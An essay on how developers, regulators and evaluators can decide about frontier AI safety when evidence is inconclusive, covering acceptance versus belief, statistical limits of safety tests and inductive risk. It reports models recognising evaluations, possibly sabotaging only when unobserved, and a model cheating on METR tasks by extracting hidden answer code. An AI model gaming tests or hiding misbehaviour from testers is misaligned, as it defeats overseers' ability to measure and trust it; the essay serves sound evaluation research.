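# Deciding on AI safety when the evidence is inconclusive

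## What it means to decide when the evidence is declared inconclusive

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" here means, roughly, that a model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it paused part of its internal work on the model anyway. What entitles a company, or anyone else, to act on a statement like that?

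Regulators, judges, safety testers and developers often have to decide about an AI system that might do serious harm after admitting that they cannot tell whether it is dangerous. Such an admission is a case of declared uncertainty, meaning the decision-maker's own statement that the available evidence does not settle the factual question relevant to the decision. Decision-makers who claim to know whether a model is dangerous can defend a restriction by citing its danger or a release by citing its safety. Those who have declared uncertainty can use neither defence and need another.

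### Some terms from AI safety

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data. Developers do not program them one by one, so they have to find out afterwards what the model can do. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. In cybersecurity, for instance, testers may give the model software with a known flaw and see whether it can write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine.

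A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

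No test directly measures whether a model has reached "Critical". OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, it can add what it calls deep dives, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. People then have to judge what the evidence shows, and two competent people could disagree about the same scores. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

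### Believing, suspending judgement and acting as if

A reader could take the August announcement to mean that OpenAI believed Astra was Critical, that it had no settled view, or that it was treating Astra as Critical to be careful. These positions are easy to confuse, and the differences matter because each needs different reasons to justify it.

To believe a claim is to take it to be true, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it. Confidence comes in degrees, which philosophers often write as numbers from 0 to 1 and tie to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open, so her degree of belief is 0.75. Lotteries suggest that believing something takes more than a high enough number. A person who holds one ticket among ten thousand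 can put her chance of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the question as open, yet believe that her son is at school, which she considers less probable. So even if a developer attached a percentage to "this model is dangerous", nobody could tell from the percentage whether the developer believed it.

Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, recognise a neutral option beside belief and disbelief. *Suspended Judgment* (Friedman, 2013) quotes definitions that describe it mainly as refraining from both, but argues that suspended judgement is, or at least involves, a genuine attitude. *Being Neutral* (McGrath, 2021) gives a short argument that neutrality requires more than the absence of belief and disbelief, since rocks lack both and nobody would call them neutral. The point applies fairly well to organisations. A company that has never tested its model for cyber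 capability has no belief about it, but it has not suspended judgement in the sense that matters for declared uncertainty.

Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from acting as if it were true, which they call acceptance. For Cohen, belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. *Belief, Acceptance, What happens in Groups* quotes him as saying that to accept a claim is to adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but not act on that belief until she has checked it, because a fall could injure her badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this example to the philosopher Michael Bratman. Conversely, a scientist may doubt that a theory is literally true and still build her research on it.

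Acceptance can also depend on context. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another where it is just as relevant. A developer might therefore treat a model as Critical when it configures its networks but decline to assert in a scientific paper that the model is Critical. This is honest as long as the developer says whether it is acting on the claim or asserting it.

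For institutions, acceptance is a more useful notion than belief. Some philosophers deny that groups have beliefs at all, and it is unclear what it would take for a company of several thousand people to believe something about Astra, but a company can certainly adopt a policy. If Cohen is right that belief is involuntary, nobody can command it, but a law or a board can require an organisation to treat a model as dangerous, to give its reasons and to stop. Questions of legitimacy are about the policy, not the belief.

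### Why doing nothing is a decision

Suspending judgement may keep a person out of trouble in matters of belief, but philosophers dispute whether action has any counterpart. In *What do we do when we suspend judgement*, Meylan quotes the philosopher Selim Berker as saying that it has none, and that this is one of the most striking differences between action and belief. Meylan replies that a person can refrain in both cases. She may be right about what goes on in the person who refrains, but refraining from action still has consequences. Schwitzgebel makes this point in *Guest-poster Eric Schwitzgebel wonders*, where he remarks in an aside about ancient sceptics that even staying in bed all day is an action.

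The effect of not deciding depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if nobody proves anything. If an agency postpones its decision for a year on a model already on sale, the model stays on sale and people can keep trying to misuse it. If the model is unreleased, the same delay keeps it unreleased. That also harms people, if OpenAI is right that such models can help defenders find and repair security flaws before attackers use them. The agency may feel equally uncommitted in both cases, but it risks a missed hazard (treating something dangerous as safe) in the first and a false alarm (treating something safe as dangerous) in the second.

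Partial measures also have drawbacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Because every option has drawbacks, an undecided decision-maker cannot justify inaction just by pointing out that the evidence is incomplete, since that would count equally against acting.

### Who may wait

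Different deciders have different room to wait, and much confusion comes from applying the habits of one to another.

A scientist may usually leave a question open. Once she accepts a theory, she stops asking whether it is true and starts to build on it, but until then she can keep looking for evidence and return to the theory next year. She may even wait because she expects better evidence soon. Working scientists will find that reason sensible, but McGrath treats it as a puzzle for the traditional view, which holds that only the strength of one's present epistemic position should bear on whether to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment. Waiting is harder to defend when the scientist is advising someone who has to act this week.

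A court usually has to rule for one of the parties to a dispute, even if the judge thinks the evidence is balanced. It can adjourn, appoint an expert or make an interim order, but it cannot normally end a case with "we do not know". Courts handle this with rules on the burden of proof, which fix in advance who loses if the evidence falls short.

When the evidence is inconclusive, a regulator's decision depends on the statute. A legislature may forbid an agency to restrict a product until the agency has shown a hazard, or it may keep the product off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe, as most countries do with new medicines. Given the same inconclusive evidence, an official would have to allow the product under the first law and block it under the second. Some statutes let the agency take precautions before it has proof.

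An AI developer decides under its own policy, at least where no law applies. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. It may find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Even before any finding, OpenAI commits to start work on the safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. The company can therefore keep investigating, as a scientist can, and act in the meantime, somewhat as a regulator can. It can also change its own rules, while a regulator would have to ask the legislature to change its statute. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

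Outside evaluators are closer to scientists. They test a model and report the results. Someone else makes the decision unless a law or contract gives the evaluators a veto. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings them in when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible".

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Some doubts about a model are more tractable than others. Economists have had terms for this difference since Knight (1921) separated risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. Under risk, one can measure the probabilities. A company that insures houses against fire does not know which houses will burn, but it can set a premium using its records of many thousands of similar houses. Someone opening the first café on a street faces uncertainty in Knight's sense, because she has no such records of comparable cafés.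 According to Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight*, Knight regarded profit as the entrepreneur's return for bearing this uncertainty.

The café owner may still put the chance of lasting the year at, say, three in four, and people who know the street may give a similar estimate. Deep uncertainty begins when no single set of probabilities for the possible outcomes can be defended as the right one. Parents face it when they wonder which profession will give a small child a good living in forty years. Sensible people will offer them very different odds, each with an argument behind it, and the profession the child ends up in may not exist yet.

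This matters because the usual way of weighing a precaution requires a single probability. Suppose a precaution would avert a harm 100 times as large as the burden it imposes. On average, it is worth taking if the probability of the harm exceeds 1%. If defensible estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the precaution is worth taking under some of them but not others. It is debatable whether AI developers face deep uncertainty or only the café owner's kind. The answer may differ between a cyberattack, where testers can at least watch a model attempt one, and something like the loss of human control over AI systems, which has no track record.

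### Three tests of legitimacy

A decision made when the evidence has been declared inconclusive is legitimate if the decision-maker had the authority to make it, gave reasons that fit the evidence, and left it open to challenge and correction. The OpenAI framework shows how each of these separate requirements can be harder to meet than it looks.

An agency gets its authority to decide from a statute, while a developer has it because it owns the model, and the developer's internal rules determine who may exercise it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, if necessary without the group. These rules settle who decides inside the company, but the power to decide includes "accepting any residual risks", and a severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, would affect thousands of people, most of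 whom have presumably never been asked. OpenAI could point out that car makers also accept risks on behalf of strangers, but car makers do so largely within limits that legislatures have set.

Reasons fit the evidence when the decision-maker claims neither more nor less than the evidence supports. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may cite this as grounds for further tests and tighter security, but it may not treat the inconclusive result as proof of either danger or safety. Because evidence alone never completes the argument, the decision-maker must also explain which error would be worse and why the chosen measure is a better response than a lighter one.

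A decision is open to challenge if someone other than the decision-maker can contest it and a good objection can change it. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by the chief executive, employees may report suspected breaches, and the company reviews the framework at least once a year. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, again describes oversight by a board committee. These are real checks, but they are all internal. A security researcher who thinks OpenAI has restricted a model too little, or a customer who thinks it has restricted the model too much, can complain publicly but has no right under the framework to have the decision reviewed.

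A decision can pass one test and fail another. A minister with clear statutory power to ban a model might do so without good reason, because of a film she saw. An independent laboratory might publish a careful, reproducible case for withdrawing the same model and invite criticism, but have no power to withdraw it. A developer might weigh the evidence scrupulously and restrict the model, but keep both the decision and its grounds secret, so nobody else could find a mistake in them.

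Asking whether things turned out well does not help either. Someone who climbs an unchecked ladder and comes down unhurt was still careless. On 1 September 2026, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. That finding cannot count in favour of the August decision to pause, because nobody had it in August, and the opposite finding would not have counted against it.

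The outcomes of many decisions, taken together, do give some evidence of how well they were made. If nine in ten of an agency's emergency bans turn out to be groundless, something is probably wrong with how it reaches them. But finding this out requires knowing what would have happened without each ban, and precautions tend to keep anyone from learning that. If a restricted model never does any harm, the restriction may have prevented a disaster, or the model may have been harmless without it.

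## What an inconclusive safety test shows

People usually declare uncertainty about an AI model after a test. Suppose testers let one group use the model, keep it from another, and find that both do about equally well at a dangerous task. They report "no significant difference", which means only that chance could easily have produced a gap as large as the one they saw. Many readers wrongly take it to mean that the model makes no difference. A small enough test will nearly always find no significant difference, even if the model is dangerous.

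### Intervals, power and harm limits

A confidence interval is more informative. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If the study were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value 95% of the time. Testers who find an interval of −1 to +2 percentage points for the difference between two groups have learned that the model has little effect, while those who find an interval of −20 to +25 points have learned almost nothing. Both would report "no significant difference", because both intervals contain zero.

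A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A night guard who glances into a warehouse for two seconds and sees nobody has run a low-power test for intruders. Power depends on the number of participants or runs, the size of the effect, and how often the outcome happens. Testers have to guess that frequency when they plan a study, and their guess can be far off.

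To support a claim of safety, testers have to reverse the usual test. In equivalence testing, they first set a harm limit, the largest increase in dangerous performance that they would still treat as negligible. They may claim safety only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. (Strictly, an equivalence test has a limit on each side, and statisticians call the one-sided version a non-inferiority test.) Testers have to set the limit before they see the interval because otherwise they could always choose a limit just above it.

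Equivalence testing also gives developers a reason to recruit more participants. In an ordinary test, a developer who hopes to report "no difference" benefits from a small sample, because it produces a wide interval that will probably include zero. In an equivalence test, a wide interval will probably cross the harm limit, so the developer cannot claim equivalence. Statistics cannot determine where the limit should be, since that depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

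### What sixty clean runs show

Many AI tests have no comparison group. Testers run the model n times and count how often it does the dangerous thing. If it never does, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 60 clean runs, for example, the upper bound is about 5%, so the model could still do the dangerous thing in about one run in 20.

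In drug safety, regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it when planning for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

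A 5% rate of dangerous help is high for AI misuse, because someone who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting that help at least once. Lowering the upper bound to one in a thousand at 95% confidence requires 3,000 clean runs. Higher confidence requires more runs, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so 60 clean runs give an upper bound of between 7% and 8%.

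All of this assumes that the runs are independent of one another and representative of how people will use the model. AI tests often break both assumptions. Suppose the 60 runs are ten attempts at each of six tasks. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason, so the later attempts add little. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per task and r, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike the attempts at one task are. If r is 0.5, the 60 runs are worth about 11, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 24%. If r is 1, they are worth only six, and the bound rises to about 39%. (These two figures come from the exact equation, since *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three only for samples above 30.)

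Unrepresentative runs are harder to correct for. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent three working days looking for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. It found none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, includes the institute's warning that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. A model of the second kind would produce a clean run whenever it thought it might be observed. The rule of three would then give a reassuring bound on how often the model sabotages research under observation, but not on how often it does so when it is confident it won't be caught.

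### A trial with 153 participants

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work that resembles the steps for making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. For eight weeks, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did. If AI help had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

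The difference is −1.4 percentage points. Its confidence interval is calculated from an interval for each group. Wilson's standard formula puts the true completion rate between 2.0% and 12.6% with AI and between 2.8% and 14.5% without it. The rate with AI could therefore be 7.4 points higher than observed, and the rate without AI 3.7 points lower. Both are unlikely to happen at once, so Newcombe's method, which Hong and colleagues use, takes the square root of the sum of their squares instead of adding them. The upper end of the interval is −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²), or +6.9 points. The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower end of −9.9 points.

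A regulator who had set a harm limit of 10 percentage points could conclude that AI help stayed below it, but one who had set a limit of 5 points could not. The researchers would have needed about 1,100 people in each group to narrow the interval to two points either way, assuming identical completion rates of about 6%. In relative terms, the trial's interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the completion rate without AI, which rules out a tripling but not a doubling. These are after-the-fact interpretations, however. Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which tests for a benefit from AI help and doesn't require a harm limit.

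The result still rules out some forecasts. The researchers planned the trial assuming that AI help would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Increases of 21.6 and 15 points both lie far outside the interval, so anyone who feared an effect that large from these models has good reason to be less worried.

Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power, but completion rates were far lower than they had assumed. They calculate that the trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

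"No significant difference" is even less reassuring on one of the individual tasks, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group. The interval for that difference runs from −1.8 to +28.1 points, and the P value was 0.059, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value was 0.025. Neither analysis is decisive, because leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes. But it would be odd for a regulator's view of AI help to depend on whether the P value was above or below 0.05.

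After the main analysis, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial. It estimates that AI help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% Bayesian credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper figure matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) Given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in this interval, and an 85.5% probability that AI help has some positive effect. Pooling uses much more data than the results from the nine people who finished the core sequence, but the researchers chose this analysis after the fact, and its result depends on how similar one believes the tasks are. The result leans towards a modest benefit and, like the main analysis, cannot rule out a doubling of the chance of success.

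None of these intervals accounts for newer models or for users who have had another year of practice. The intervals reflect chance variation in who took part and how they fared. The participants used 2025 systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

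### When more trials would not help

The novice trial had too few successes, and more participants would have narrowed its intervals. Four other problems can make a test inconclusive, and running more trials fixes none of them because it only measures the wrong thing more precisely.

Testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on context, prompting and the tools it is connected to. In the novice trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyse. Better training might have helped them, although using the models more was not associated with greater success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check. The software around a model also affects its results. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the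 forum LessWrong, notes that with one experimental scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a threshold of 100-fold. Repeating a test many times with a poor scaffold would measure the model's performance with that scaffold more precisely, but would not show what the model could do with a better one.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Frontier models beat experts on written biology tests, yet novices with these models completed the core sequence no more often than novices without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, which novices may be unable to do. A model's high score on a written test is therefore poor evidence of what a novice could do with it, and the novice trial is poor evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

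A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold, but it becomes too easy to do this once models reach its ceiling. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which its benchmarks could no longer rule out the next threshold for autonomous AI research. The company ruled it out anyway, mainly on staff impressions of the model's work and an internal survey, which *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* puts at 16 people. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that if a model aces every test for a property, either it should be presumed to have the property or the tests should have been better. Anthropic could accept that the tests should have been better, since it says it may build harder tasks. Until it has them, a small survey of its own employees is weak evidence that the model is safe.

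The last problem, probably the hardest to fix, is that a model may recognise the test or game it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for misalignment (roughly, aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend), received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time, and declined to give a formal assessment. According to the summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed for Anthropic's system card, the testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo was right not to report its lack of findings as a pass.

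A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In the UK AISI tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked it which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. In later work that included two newer Anthropic models, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when prompted.

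One response is to argue separately that the test would have caught the problem. Anthropic did this in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, reviewed the report. Anthropic claims that its assessment found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment like this one. The second claim serves the same purpose as statistical power in a trial, but readers have to judge the argument for it because it can't be calculated from a sample size the way power can.

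### A firm judgement without a usable measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. Cheating, or gaming the test, means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

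| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success assumes it could. The cheating run does not show which is true. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. More runs might narrow each interval but would not show which way of scoring is right. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

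METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could base a similar judgement partly on its own measurement, a time horizon of 162 minutes with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. For Sol, it relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

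This argument is reasonable if full automation is still far off, because rough evidence that Sol resembled other leading models may then be enough to place it below that threshold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that the 11.3-hour estimate is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, though this comparison depends on scoring every cheating attempt as a failure.

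But a trend shows what to expect from an ordinary new model, and evaluators test each model because it might not be ordinary. Only the benchmark scores could reveal a sudden jump, but they came from the developer, and a model that games METR's tasks may game other tests too. METR discloses that OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The judgement may well be correct, but readers should treat it as informed expert opinion.

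METR found some reassurance in Sol's misbehaviour. The cheating was fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents and passed them on, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour would then look the same to testers. According to METR, telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide.

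## How scientists and courts settle a question without certainty

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, even though it had no measurement of the model that it trusted. Its staff must have judged that the remaining evidence was good enough. More cautious evaluators might have waited for more. The evidence alone could not show which choice was right, because how much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of being wrong.

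### Inductive risk

The classic argument that scientists must make value judgments comes from Rudner (1953), *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It concerns how scientists accept or reject hypotheses, not how they choose which problems to study, where his opponents already admitted that values have an influence. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. She should demand a great deal of evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept less evidence that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously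 asked themselves that question.

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term they owe to Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting hypotheses requires moral judgements, scientists should not accept them. They should instead report how probable each hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Suppose tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist only accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is virus-free, the verdict will be unsuitable for one of them. Always using the strictest standard would deny the vet a vaccine that is safe enough for monkeys.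 And a scientist who studies a general law of nature cannot foresee all the decisions that will depend on it.

Rudner had anticipated this argument. To report that a probability is 0.9, he argued, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.9, so she still has to decide whether she has enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that it does not closely resemble how science is actually done. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability attached.

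Jeffrey's advice is good for anyone whose results inform many different decisions, and that includes most outside evaluators of AI models. An evaluator who reports only that a model is "safe" has weighed the two possible errors on behalf of readers who might weigh them differently. But she may have to make similar choices to reach a probability. METR's estimate for Sol, for instance, depended on how it scored the cheating. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She thinks they have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

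### Where values may enter

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows how early these choices begin. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a widespread pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers, but pathologists evaluated them in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, a contractor working for the paper industry assembled seven pathologists, who settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

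A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless risks making dioxin look safer than it is, while one who classes them all as cancer risks making it look more dangerous. Researchers can normally reduce this bias by not telling pathologists which animals received the chemical. That did not fully work in the dioxin study, because slides from the two higher doses also showed other liver damage, which pathologists could recognise as a sign of exposure. A regulator who sees only the final count cannot tell which error the pathologists were more willing to risk.

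This does not entitle scientists to reach whatever conclusion they like. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, distinguishes between direct and indirect roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason for a choice, as when a researcher rejects an experiment because it would make primates suffer. It plays an indirect role when it only helps her decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given the consequences of a mistake. Douglas accepts direct roles in choosing projects and methods. When scientists interpret evidence, she allows social and ethical values only an indirect role, because otherwise wanting a drug to be safe would count as a reason to believe that it is. By this standard, an AI developer may require more clean test runs because a mistake could kill thousands of people, but it may not count an ambiguous result as a pass just to meet a launch date.

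Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objects that the distinction is ambiguous because it might concern either a value's logical role or whether the consequences are intended. Douglas replies that she means the logical role. Other critics doubt that anyone could enforce the distinction, since scientists do not always know their own reasoning. Douglas suggests watching how they respond to new evidence. A scientist who worries about the consequences of error should change her position as the uncertainty shrinks. If she never does, either she gives almost no weight to one kind of error or she is treating her values as evidence. Douglas would stop relying on her in either case. This seems a workable check on AI developers too, if they publish their reasoning for each successive model.

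### How probable is probable enough

If someone can put a probability on the danger and compare the costs of the two errors, she can calculate how probable the danger must be before she should act on it. Jeffrey's example of a decision is whether to skate on a frozen lake. Let p be the probability that the ice is too thin. Staying off sound ice is a false alarm, which costs an afternoon's skating (C_fa). Skating on thin ice is a missed hazard, which costs a soaking (C_mh). Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, staying off the ice costs (1 − p) × C_fa and skating costs p × C_mh. Staying off is therefore better if

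p × C_mh > (1 − p) × C_fa

which is the same as

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_mh).

Jeffrey's skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so p, the probability that it breaks, is 0.2. If a soaking is exactly as bad as a lost afternoon, the threshold is 0.5 and she should skate. If a soaking is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 and she should stay off, even though her opinion of the ice is the same.

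The formula works for any claim that someone has to treat as either true or false. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. In a criminal trial, the claim is that the defendant is guilty, and a false alarm means convicting an innocent person. If that is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. For an AI model that might help someone commit mass murder, a missed hazard could easily be nineteen times worse than a false alarm. If so, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and a developer could be right to treat the model as dangerous even while thinking it very probably safe.

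Each cost in the formula is how much worse a mistake is than the correct decision. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a harm of 100, wrongly omitting it is 99 worse than taking it, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

The threshold of 0.05 is not the 0.05 of significance testing. It applies to the probability that a model is dangerous, given the test result. A significance level is the probability of a positive result if the model is harmless. Suppose testers examine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Their test wrongly flags 5% of the harmless models and correctly flags 36% of the dangerous ones. (The novice trial turned out to have about the same power.)

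| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 36 | 64 |
| 900 harmless models | 45 | 855 |

More than half of the 81 flagged models are harmless. Rudner overlooked this possibility when he wrote in a footnote that someone who uses the 0.05 level will be wrong one time in twenty. Of the 919 unflagged models, 64 (7%) are dangerous. If a missed hazard is nineteen times worse than a false alarm, the developers should therefore treat all 1,000 models as dangerous, whatever the test shows. The test meets the usual standard of significance but is too weak to affect their decision.

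Changing the significance level reduces either false positives or false negatives but increases the other. To reduce both, researchers need a larger or more accurate study, which is often expensive. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats.

### Standards of proof

Courts have something like these thresholds in their standards of proof. In most civil cases, the claimant has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities (Americans say by a preponderance of the evidence), meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. In criminal cases, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American courts also have an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for decisions such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against her will. Judges rarely put numbers on the two higher standards, but commentators often suggest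 a probability of about 0.75 for clear and convincing evidence and 0.9 or more for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Justice John Harlan, in the 1970 US Supreme Court case *In re Winship*, explained the different standards of proof by comparing the harm each kind of mistake does. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, a mistake in the claimant's favour is no worse than one in the defendant's favour. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go. The error-cost formula therefore gives a threshold of 0.5 for the lawsuit and a much higher one for the trial.

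But a probability above one half isn't always enough to win in court. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom have paid. The organiser sues one spectator at random and offers no other evidence. The probability that she sneaked in is 0.501, but hardly anyone thinks the organiser should win. If he did, he could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who had paid. Courts generally want evidence about the particular defendant, which the organiser doesn't have. METR's appeal to the long-term trend in AI capabilities has a similar weakness.

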